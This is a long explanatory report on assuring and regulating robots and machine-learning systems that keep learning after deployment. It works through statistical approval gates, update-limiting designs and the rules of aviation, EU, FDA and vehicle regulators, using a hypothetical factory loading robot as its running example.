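In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tested part of such a gate for the US Navy, which wants software that can track activity on carrier decks. Each network in their image classifier has an active set of weights that keeps learning and a reserve set that stays mostly fixed. Before the active set can replace the reserve set, the new weights must meet the safety and performance standards and a human supervisor must approve the change. The operator can switch off the approval requirement. The old weights must also either fail the standards or, if the operator has chosen to maximise performance, do worse than the new ones.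 By default, a version that meets the standards stays in place even when a better one is available, which makes sense if every swap carries some risk.

The experiments used images of handwritten digits that were increasingly rotated over time. The classifier started with digits rotated by up to 20 degrees. Retraining made no significant difference to accuracy when the data changed quickly, but when the data changed slowly, retraining with fast replacement of old training data kept the classifier useful well beyond its original range. Each result is an average of three runs. The paper gives the rotation as 10 degrees per step in the fast trials and 5 to 20 in the slow ones, so it is unclear what made the slow trials easier. The pattern is still plausible, because an approval gate helps only if a retrained classifier can pass it before conditions change again.

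Goodman and colleagues could not measure accuracy on live data because the images arrive unlabelled. Their monitor instead used the networks' confidence and similar scores, which correlated with accuracy in the tests. But the system also adds images it has labelled confidently to its own training data, so it can train on labels that are confident but wrong. If the operator has switched off human approval, no one outside the system would catch these errors. The framework also includes a "certifier" meant to predict whether the system will keep meeting its requirements, but the team left testing it to future work.

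### Testing a candidate on the old policy's records

Trial runs on real machines expose people to the candidate. Importance weighting avoids this by estimating the candidate's performance from runs that the old policy has already completed. It gives a recorded run more weight if the candidate would have been more likely to act that way. The weight of run i is a product over its steps,

wᵢ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

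and the estimate is the average of wᵢGᵢ over all n runs, where Gᵢ is the total reward of run i.

Suppose the loading robot can hold a blank by the rim or by the hub. The old policy chose the rim in 800 of 1,000 loads and seated 720 of those blanks. It chose the hub in the other 200 and seated 196, so its overall success rate was 91.6%. The candidate policy, which has never moved the arm, would choose the hub 80% of the time. Each recorded hub load therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each rim load a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The candidate's estimated success rate is (196 × 4 + 720 × 0.25)/1,000 = 96.4%.

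That estimate could be due to luck. High-confidence policy improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015, cited in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, 2023) accepts a candidate policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is high enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines a learning algorithm as safe if the probability that it proposes a policy with performance below a chosen level ρ₋ is at most δ. The factory can set ρ₋ to the old policy's success rate to protect its current performance.

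Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, provides one such bound:

lower bound = estimate − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where b is the largest value that any wᵢGᵢ can take, which is 4 here. With δ = 5% and 1,000 loads, the bound is 96.4% − 15.5% = 80.9%. This is below 91.6%, so the candidate has to wait. If the estimate stayed the same, the bound would pass 91.6% after about 10,400 loads, or three weeks at 500 loads a day. Running the candidate itself would settle the matter in about 650 loads, but only by letting it act before the check was complete.

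A t-test would need only about 2,650 recorded loads, but it assumes that the average of the weighted results follows a bell curve. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls algorithms that use this test "semi-safe" because they would be safe if this reasonable but false assumption were true. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also uses a t-test to put a confidence bound on a new policy's safety before release, so it gives only this weaker guarantee. The 2020 paper adds that calling a policy safe in this sense describes our belief given the data, not the policy itself.

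Importance weighting works for a few large choices, such as which grip to use, but not for long sequences of decisions. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second load has 200 steps. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the old policy to take each recorded action, the run's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few runs then determine the whole estimate, and b becomes so large that the bound is useless.

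The factory also learns little about new hazards from this method. If the old policy never crossed the walkway, the records contain no crossings to weight. If it never touched anyone, every recorded harm is zero, so the method estimates zero harm for every candidate, however dangerous. The calculation takes seconds, and engineers can verify the code once because it doesn't change when the policy does. They also have to verify that the robot logs the probability of each action correctly, since an error there distorts all the weights.

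### What happens after fifty tests

Even a good test becomes unreliable when the factory uses it often enough. The robot with worn finger pads drops three blanks in 10,000 loads without an update, one after a good update and 100 after a bad one. If one update in ten is bad and there is no gate, the expected rate after an update is about 11 in 10,000, so the factory would do better not to update the robot.

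If each candidate must first complete 300 supervised loads without a drop, a bad candidate passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a good one with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. Only about 0.6% of those that pass are bad, and the expected drop rate falls to about 1.6 in 10,000 loads. The trial takes little more than half a working day and makes learning the better choice.

But the bad candidates keep coming. If 50 unacceptable candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

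1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If a robot produces a candidate policy every night and one in ten is bad, it will have produced 50 bad candidates after 500 nights, or two working years. By then, at least one bad policy has almost certainly been in service, even if every test used the conventional 5% threshold.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It divides the permitted error equally among the tests, and it works even if the test results are not independent. To keep the total chance of passing a bad candidate at or below 5% over 50 tests, each test may have an error of only 5%/50 = 0.1%. The supervised trial then has to last about 690 loads instead of 300. The increase is modest because the number of loads grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

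A robot that keeps learning has no fixed number of tests, so engineers can give the k-th candidate a permitted error of 5%/(k(k + 1)). These amounts add up to no more than 5% however long the robot learns. The first candidate needs about 370 loads without a drop, the 50th about 1,080 and the 500th about 1,540. At 500 loads a day on one robot, the last of these trials takes about three days, which is too slow to test a new candidate every night. Splitting the trial among several robots would shorten it but expose more people to an unapproved policy.

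The correction assumes that the test data wasn't used to train the candidate. If engineers feed detailed scores from the fixed tests back into training, later candidates will fit those tests better without necessarily getting safer. The factory should therefore keep some test cases hidden from the learner and replace them from time to time. Someone also has to count the failed candidates, because if a team discards 49 failures and reports one pass at the 5% level, that pass means very little even if each calculation is correct.

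The 300-load trial is a good filter for dropped blanks, but rare injuries are much harder to catch this way. A candidate that touches someone once in 10,000 loads has a 97% chance of completing the trial without incident. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would take about 69,000 loads, or 138 days on one robot. This is the familiar problem of proving a low failure rate from operation alone. The gate therefore also needs ways to limit what an update can alter.

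### Changing less, so that less needs checking

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes three places to store what a robot learns in service: external memory, separate modules and the shared parameters of the policy. Changes to shared parameters can improve many skills at once but may damage old ones. Memory and modules reduce this interference, but the system then has to select the right entry or module at the right moment, and the frozen parts don't improve. The survey concludes that engineers have to retest earlier skills on the same evolving system whichever design they choose.

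The company Skylark Labs uses only the memory approach for learning after deployment. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose neural networks are frozen before it is deployed and which stores everything it learns later in "capsules". Each capsule holds a recorded movement, the positions of the objects during the recording, and a code for the situation that should activate the capsule. To use a capsule, the robot shifts and rotates the movement to fit the objects in front of it, then checks the planned path for collisions, reach and joint limits before moving.

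The robot writes a new capsule only if the frozen policy is uncertain, the situation is near the edge of an existing capsule's range, and the sensors confirm that the movement succeeded. Suppose the loading robot has a capsule for flat castings and seats one with a small lip. It would store the adjusted movement and could start from that movement when it handles a casting with a slightly larger lip. Writing a capsule doesn't change the frozen parameters or any existing capsule.

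Singh and colleagues report that this growth raised the average success rate of individual skills from 74.0% to 87.9%. Success on whole tasks rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points on the five physical machines. If a task consisted of three skills that failed independently, the reported gain per skill would raise task success from about 41% to 68%. Singh and colleagues warn that the two figures are different measures and should not be multiplied in this way. Even so, the figure for whole tasks is closer to what a factory would notice.

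Their evidence on forgetting is stronger but comes only from simulation. Across five successive environments, earlier skills lost an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a network's parameters. Singh and colleagues did not retest the physical machines on their earlier tasks after they had grown.

Capsules appeal to assessors because each one acts only within a limited range of situations. If the lipped-casting capsule cannot activate during any other job, the factory has to recheck only loads that resemble that casting. That limit depends on the code the system assigns to each situation. If a lipped casting and a cracked one have the same code, the robot will use the same movement for both. The store also has a fixed size, so the system merges similar capsules and deletes unused ones. Merging can change a skill after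 its last test, even if nobody has taught or corrected it since.

Approval here depends on a sensor check attached to each capsule. The system fills in this check automatically from the original demonstration, and a capsule written in the field inherits the check of the capsule it came from, so an error in the check can pass through many generations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the check accepts a bad movement, and that a wrong capsule can persist and be reused. They designed the writing step to fit within a single control cycle, a fraction of a second, which would leave no time for a person to review a capsule before the robot uses it. They have not yet measured the step's speed in the field.

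Other skill libraries have similar checks. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system that adds a skill to its library only after the robot has performed it successfully without supervision, and stores the evidence of that run. If a single success is enough, a skill that fails half the time has a 50% chance of being added. NVIDIA says its own system ASPIRE, which builds a skill library around a frozen language model, still needs robust success detection, safe resets and safety monitoring for real-world use.

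Freezing a robot's parameters does not make it a learned system in the FAA's sense. *Teach and Grow* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations while its parameters stay the same, and notes that this learning changes the behaviours the robot can retrieve and carry out. An assessor who compared only the parameters of the March and June robots would find no difference.

Small add-on modules are a middle option between a memory and full retraining. For a network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a LoRA module of rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Training so few numbers can still cause a large change in behaviour, such as sending the robot across the walkway. A robot that keeps retraining the same module can also still forget what it learned earlier, as the LoRA result shows. Using a separate module for each skill, as in the adapters from the Technical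 University of Munich, avoids this forgetting. However, the part that selects a module then becomes safety-critical, and engineers have to retest it whenever they add a module.

Changing one component can cause problems elsewhere in the system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driverless car with three components that were each reasonable alone: a path planner, a steering controller that turned the wheels slowly at low speed to protect them, and a safety system that braked when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle. When the planner produced a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the car could not steer fast enough and drifted off the path. The safety system then braked, the lower speed limited the steering even more, and the car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection. A loading robot that learned to turn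 more quickly could start a similar cycle with its safety monitor, even if the monitor had not changed.

### Reusing part of an assurance case

Engineers also need a way to decide which old evidence is still valid after a change. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes reusing the parts of an assurance case that the change doesn't affect. It builds on AMLAS, an earlier method from the same University of York group, which assembles a safety case for a machine learning component in six stages, from defining its scope to deploying it. Without reuse, every retraining would require repeating all six stages.

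Transfer assurance starts before deployment, when engineers search the assurance case for assumptions that could stop being true and build a monitor for each. For instance, if a speech recogniser's case relies on recordings of adults, a monitor should detect children's voices. For the loading robot, monitors could track the weight of the blanks, the gloss of the floor and how often people enter the aisle.

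When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess which parts of the case the change affects. They may find that a restriction, such as keeping the robot out of the hall with the glossy floor, is enough. If they decide to retrain, they choose a method that affects as little of the case as possible, such as freezing most of the network's layers. They then repeat only the affected assurance work and update the monitors.

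Suppose the factory retrains the robot's grip for the lipped casting. The scanner and brakes are separate hardware, so the evidence that the scanner detects a leg at three metres and that the brakes stop the base within two metres probably still holds. The same is probably true of the evidence for any claim that an independent safety layer enforces. The claim about the arm's force needs new tests.

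The division is much less clear inside a neural network. Picardi and colleagues themselves say that engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model, which undermines any argument that part of the model's behaviour is unaffected. Evidence about old training data, such as the accuracy of its labels, can safely be reused, but earlier tests of the trained network's behaviour mostly can't, even if most layers stayed frozen, because the altered layers act on everything that passes through them.

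The proposal relies on human judgement, which provides a check on the software but slows updates. Picardi and colleagues do not expect anyone to automate the impact assessment, so updates could be days or weeks apart, but hardly minutes. They consider only retraining away from the running system and say they do not yet have a strategy for models that learn incrementally. For now, transfer assurance is a way to reduce the effort of retraining and releasing a model.

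### Checking at the moment of learning

Some researchers propose alternatives to having authorities approve each version. Under Rushby's proposed just-in-time certification, part of the approval happens while the system is running. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) applies this idea to factory robots that people teach by demonstration, a case very close to the loading robot.

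Eder and colleagues start from the way safety engineers assess collaborative robots. Experts analyse the hazards of one specific task, with the robot, the workplace and the task in their finished form. A worker who teaches the robot a new task on the spot bypasses this analysis. Checking the demonstration isn't enough, because a safe demonstration can produce an unsafe movement. In one experiment they cite, a robot learned from a person how to swing up a pendulum, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because it gripped the pendulum differently. They conclude that each newly learned task needs its own assurance, as does the learning process.

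Just-in-time certification makes checking each learned change manageable by automating it. Engineers write the safety requirements in a formal language before deployment. After the robot learns something, software either tests the result against those requirements or generates a monitor that enforces them while the robot works. The software has to examine only the behaviour the robot is about to adopt, not the enormous number it could have learned.

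Suppose a worker teaches the loading robot a new route to the rack. Software could compare the planned path with a map of the floor and reject it for entering the walkway. This check could finish in seconds, so it suits a correction that should take effect within five minutes. It would also suit the shop that makes one casting for three days, where a trial of 690 loads would take up almost half the job.

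The authority then has to trust the requirements and the software that checks them, instead of the policy. Verifying the software once is feasible because it can stay the same while the policy changes. The requirements are the weaker point. A route checker with last year's floor map will approve a path through this year's walkway, and no requirement about paths and forces will detect the chip under the blank. Eder and colleagues propose a research agenda, not a tested system, so they report no error rates.

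### Approving a use in a place

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that regulators approve specific uses in specific contexts, and keep revising the list of what is approved. The loading robot might first be allowed to carry light blanks at night, when the aisle is nearly empty. It would be allowed to work the day shift later, if the evidence supported it.

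The evidence comes from three kinds of testing. Early-phase testing uses models and the laboratory. Transitional testing puts the system into real surroundings under close control and looks for conditions in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system does its real job under heavy monitoring, with no restrictions beyond those in its permission. A system that fails at any point can be sent back to an earlier kind of testing. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) add in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* that regulators should restrict or revoke a permission if performance gets worse or a new risk appears.

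The 2022 paper suggests tracking the risk with a Markov decision process in which some probabilities remain adjustable. Its example is a drone that has to land wherever it loses its radio link and could land on a delivery robot. Tall concrete buildings make a lost link more likely, so the same drone may be acceptable in a suburb but not in a city.

A simpler model shows how this could work for the loading robot. Let p be the chance that someone is in the aisle during a load, and q the chance that the robot then fails to give way. The risk per load is p × q. Suppose the regulator allows a risk of 1 in 100,000, and tests have put q at 1 in 1,000. At night, p is 0.5%, and the risk is half the limit. During the day, p is 20%, and the risk is 20 times the limit, so the robot may load only at night. If a new policy raises q to 3 in 1,000, the night risk also exceeds the limit, and the robot loses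 its permission for the night shift.

To be approved for the day shift, the robot would need a q of 1 in 20,000. Showing this from operation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 60,000 encounters without a failure. The day shift would provide about 100 encounters a day, but the robot isn't allowed to work it yet, and at night it meets only two or three people. The regulator would therefore have to rely mainly on staged encounters and simulation.

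Bakirtzis and colleagues present drug approval in the United States as proof that dynamic certification can work, because the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs for narrow uses first and widens them as evidence accumulates. The comparison is weaker for systems that keep learning. A drug keeps the same formula as its permitted uses grow, so evidence from early patients applies to later ones. But if a robot keeps learning on the night shift, its policy will have changed by the time it is considered for the day shift, and its night-shift record will partly describe policies it no longer uses. Dynamic certification can therefore establish where a given policy may be used, but each change to the policy still needs its own approval step. A regulator who checks the evidence independently could probably revise permissions over weeks or months, far more slowly than the robot learns.

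### Letting the safety argument change

An assurance case can also change with the system. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep updating after deployment. Picardi and colleagues note that this work did not consider how to update a case for machine learning components. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models. They want each component to have a written specification with a version number, including the conditions the component assumes and the properties its output should have. The specification would change with the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from service.

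The claim that the loading robot drops fewer than one blank in 1,000 loads could link directly to the log. Every night, software would recalculate the drop rate that the log supports, counting only loads by the current policy and by earlier policies that someone has justified including as relevant. If the evidence no longer supported the claim, the robot could slow down or return to the previous policy before the morning shift.

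Rewriting the argument is harder than recalculating a number. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could draft specifications and point out missing assumptions, as long as independent tools check the output. These tools can establish that a rule is consistent, traces back to a requirement and agrees with the system's observed behaviour, but not that the list of requirements is complete. For example, if the regular staff have learned to wait for the robot, a rule that assumes an empty walkway will agree with the log, even though other people may not wait.

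Software can reasonably have more authority to take permissions away from a robot than to grant them, because granting one by mistake can injure someone, whereas removing one by mistake loses the factory some production. A moderately reliable automatic check may therefore be good enough to slow the robot down overnight, while letting it drive faster can wait until a person has read the case.

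## What regulators allow

An outside authority may also have to accept each learned change, however carefully a factory checks it. Rules differ on whether a machine may change itself after approval. Civil aviation has no accepted method for allowing such changes. European product law permits them within limits that the manufacturer sets in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device together with the device. Vehicle rules mostly control how manufacturers release software updates.

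### Aviation starts with frozen models

The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned systems, which are trained before use and then stay fixed. Those rules require a designer to show that equipment does its intended job and that the effects of any failure stay within acceptable limits. In its roadmap, the FAA suggests that learning systems, which keep changing during operation, may need new rules, such as active monitoring of performance or recurrent certification, which would presumably require the developer to regain approval at intervals. The FAA gives work on learning systems a lower priority. In July 2024, it estimated that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, while learning systems would probably stay in the discovery stage for more than three. By that estimate, a method for approving learning systems would not arrive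 before mid-2027.

The roadmap is a plan and does not prohibit anything. The FAA handles novel designs through issue papers, in which it and the applicant agree how a particular project will show compliance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an example from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. A small neural network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower calculation. Collins chose this function because a bad suggestion would do little harm. It gave the FAA details of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on a method of compliance. According to the paper, the FAA's initial approvals will focus on models that do not change after deployment.

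The roadmap mentions a use for continued learning in maintenance, where software compares a real component with a digital model of it and flags the component for repair when the two differ. A wrong prediction could still matter, but a mechanic can inspect the part before the aircraft flies.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance rather than individual projects. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, limits the technology according to the harm a failure could cause. Aviation uses five levels of harm, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). EASA will initially accept supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, only below level B, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later issue.

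Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's guidance separates offline training from the use of the trained model on the aircraft. The approval covers a static model under configuration control, and a network that changed its own parameters in flight would have no static version to control. Even moving the model to a different onboard computer requires an analysis of which evidence the developer must produce again.

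By these standards, the loading robot might fail to qualify even with its learning switched off. Aviation generally classes a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people as hazardous, which corresponds to level B. A network solely responsible for keeping the arm away from workers would therefore exceed EASA's limit. One that only chose how to grip a blank might qualify at level C or D.

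A draft aerospace standard excludes learning in operation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aerospace industry, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee presented the draft at an FAA meeting in the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft covers only non-adaptive models trained offline by supervised learning, up to level C, and the committee explains that preventing online learning limits the risk. The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so it does not provide for a model that changes after qualification.

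The standard is also late. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

### What EASA's newer proposals change

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit facts and rules) and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA does not mention learning after approval in its announcement. Adding reinforcement learning does not imply permission for learning after approval, because a developer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator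 and freeze it before the first flight, as Mestres and colleagues did with their drone.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) summarises the proposal's opening chapters and describes two ideas that could make updates easier to justify. Developers could collect data in "shadow operations", which sound similar to running a candidate policy silently on working robots. A system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal, unless a failure would be catastrophic. Neither idea would authorise an aircraft to learn by itself.

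Concept papers are not binding. EASA's formal rulemaking began with the proposal NPA 2025-07, which sets out general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, so the first rules will probably assume static models too.

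One of EASA's principles could help learning systems in the longer run. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A training process resembles such a tool, and each new policy is its output. If a factory or an airline could verify every policy completely, how the policy was produced would matter much less. Nobody can yet do this for a large network, although checking one planned route against a floor map comes close to complete verification.

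Boeing's experimental taxiing network is the closest aviation equivalent of the loading robot. If the network's assurance level were low enough, Boeing could seek approval for a frozen version through a project-specific agreement. It could then retrain the network on recorded landings every few months and submit each new version. Neither the FAA's roadmap nor the draft standard includes a method for approving a network that adjusts itself after every landing.

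### The AI Act allows changes planned in advance

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, explicitly covers systems that learn after they go on sale. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

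Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes.

Suppose the maker of the loading robot declares at the outset that the robot may adjust its grip force between 20 and 40 N, and the assessor accepts tests across that range. The robot could then change its grip within the range without a new assessment. A declaration that the robot "may improve its loading through experience" would be much harder to assess, because it could allow the robot to take the shortcut across the walkway.

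It is less clear how a provider could determine changes to a neural network in advance, since nobody can list the parameter values that training will produce. The provider might instead specify the result, for example by declaring any new policy acceptable if it passes a fixed set of tests. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act refers to changes in performance as well as in the system, which could support this reading. No assessor has had to rule on it, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

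The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments were partly meant to reduce overlap with product laws, so a robot maker should check the amended text before relying on Article 43(4).

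Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn during operation to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The factory staff who learn to wait for the robot probably create this kind of feedback loop, because the robot's records then show an empty walkway. The manufacturer could weaken the loop by including staged encounters with visitors in every round of training.

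For aircraft and road vehicles, the 2024 Act requires EU lawmakers to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when they write sector rules, but it does not apply Article 43(4) directly. Section 2 contains the duty to control feedback loops, while the permission for planned changes is in Article 43(4), outside that section. EASA's rulemaking responds to Section 2, so aviation has to address the duty without automatically gaining the permission.

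The Act can also shift responsibility to the factory, because a company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If workers taught the robot to carry finished parts through another hall, and nobody had assessed that use, their employer might have to assess it.

### Machinery law separates safety functions from the rest

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more relevant to the loading robot's daily work. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so people can dispute whether the term covers a network that stopped learning before sale. It much more clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory.

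An outside body has to assess a network that keeps learning if the network performs a safety function, such as detecting people in scanner data to trigger the brakes. If a fixed, conventional monitor triggers the brakes and the network only plans the grip, this particular requirement does not apply. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to use an independent safety layer, since the rest of the robot can then learn with less outside scrutiny.

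The manufacturer's other duties still cover the whole machine. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

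Under these provisions, the walkway shortcut would be a clear violation if the manufacturer had excluded the walkway from the robot's movement space. If the manufacturer had defined that space as the entire hall, an inspector would have to show that the shortcut created a hazard, which is harder to do before anyone gets hurt. A narrow definition is safer for the people in the hall, but it restricts what the factory can teach the robot without going back to the manufacturer.

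The same robot would not need advance government approval in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces rules on machine guarding and employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Whether the robot was allowed to learn the shortcut would therefore mostly come up during an inspection or after an injury.

### Medical devices and the approved plan

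The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed procedure for approving changes before they happen. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. The plan has three parts:

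1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the software, test each change against set criteria and release it.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan can include automatic updates, which in principle permits learning in operation. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to state whether software or people will carry out each change, and whether the change will apply to every device or vary between sites or patients. The device should generally keep its intended use. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, so a plan simply to learn from experience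 would not fit the recommendation.

An authorised plan for a hypothetical powered leg brace that helps people walk after a stroke might let the software adjust the assistance at the knee between 5 and 15 newton metres for each patient. The software would have to test every new setting against fixed criteria and keep the old one if the test failed. The manufacturer would probably need a new application to extend the brace to climbing stairs, because the plan covered only walking on level ground.

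The FDA has no authority over the loading robot, but a similar plan would suit it. The description could allow new grips for castings within a certain range of weights and shapes. The protocol could require the fixed tests, the silent running and the supervised trial of 690 loads. It would also have to limit the error across all future updates combined, not just for each one.

Under such a plan, the regulator focuses on the procedure for making changes rather than on each change. This makes frequent updates practical, but a flaw in the procedure can affect every later version. If the test for a well-seated blank doesn't detect a metal chip under one edge, each new policy can pass while leaving chips there, and nobody outside the company has to review each policy.

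### Cars and the software package

Many countries, including the EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom, apply UN Regulation 156 to software updates for vehicles. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates, certified for up to three years. It must assess whether each update affects safety or anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official acceptance of a model before sale. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing it.

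The Regulation also requires a vehicle to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state after a failed over-the-air update. The manufacturer must record which software its vehicles run, and can use an identification number that links the installed software to the type approval.

These procedures suit a retrain-and-release approach. The Regulation defines an update as a package that installs a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. New network parameters sent to a fleet appear to fit that definition. If a driverless delivery van altered its own parameters overnight, the manufacturer would have no package to assess, and the identification number would no longer refer to a stable version. The Regulation does not clearly prohibit this, but the manufacturer would struggle to show that it had followed the procedures.

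Rules for automated driving impose duties on manufacturers after a vehicle is approved. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to operate a safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform in service. UN members have drafted a broader regulation that combines a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring. Service data can reveal that a vehicle's behaviour has become less safe, but collecting them does not by itself authorise the vehicle to change its driving policy.

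The United States has no comparable federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acts mainly through investigations and recalls. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software after some of its cars had passed stopped school buses. States may attach conditions to their permits, but no federal authority has to approve each new version of Waymo's driving policy, so the company largely does its own checks before each release.

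### One correction under each set of rules

Suppose a worker corrects the loading robot's grip for a casting with a lip. The robot could apply the correction within minutes, or the manufacturer could include it in a tested monthly update. Applied to the robot or its nearest equivalent, the rules lead to different results:

| Rules | Correction within minutes | Tested monthly update |
|---|---|---|
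| FAA and EASA | No accepted method | Each version needs safety assurance |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Possible if planned and documented in advance | New assessment only after a substantial modification |
| Machinery Regulation | Possible within the defined task and space if it creates no hazard; a learning safety component needs outside assessment | Same limits; an unplanned change that affects safety may need a new assessment |
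| FDA change plan | Possible if the plan includes this automatic change | Possible under the plan; other significant changes need a new application |
| UN Regulation 156 | No procedure that clearly fits | Manufacturer assesses it; authority must act if it affects the type approval |

All five sets of rules include a way to permit the monthly update. Whether they permit the immediate correction depends on how well the manufacturer predicted it. The manufacturer could cover this casting in advance if it had tested lips up to 5 mm high, but not if it had considered only flat castings.

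### Caution and its cost

Aviation has good reason to be cautious about learning in operation. EASA excludes even frozen networks from levels A and B because developers still lack accepted ways to meet some of its requirements. An authority that cannot yet assess a frozen network at those levels has little basis for accepting one that changes between flights.

A fixed version that somebody has signed off also makes it much easier to establish who accepted the system's behaviour. The FAA points out that aviation safety depends on designers taking responsibility for their designs. But when a worker teaches the loading robot a bad habit, the manufacturer wrote the learning rule, the worker supplied the example and the factory decided who could teach.

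Delaying a good update can also cause harm. The 40 loading robots handle a total of 20,000 blanks a day, and with worn finger pads they drop six a day instead of two. If an update that corrects this waits 90 days for approval, the delay causes 360 additional drops. A bad update that raised the drop rate to 100 in 10,000 would cause 200 drops a day. It would take less than two days to cause that many additional drops, but the factory would probably notice the problem on the first day.

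That reasoning works for frequent, visible and minor failures. If an update raised the rate of serious injuries from one in ten million loads to one in 200,000, the fleet would run for ten days on average before the first injury. Releasing updates quickly and reversing them quickly is therefore reasonable for dropped blanks, if a drop cannot hurt anyone, but not for contact with people. This supports EASA's approach of setting limits by the severity of failure.

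The draft aviation standard does not apply that approach to learning. It excludes online learning at level D as well as level C, even though level D failures have only minor effects. If Collins's altitude tool kept learning from the fuel that flights actually used, a poor suggestion would waste fuel, and the pilot could reject it. Excluding such a tool does little for safety and makes it harder to gain the low-risk experience that the FAA wants before it approves anything more critical.

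Developers can also gain that experience with experimental aircraft and small drones, which the FAA recommends for early work with AI. An individual project could still propose its own method of compliance, but the developer would have to work out the evidence with the authority from the beginning, which is easier for a large company such as Collins than for a small one.

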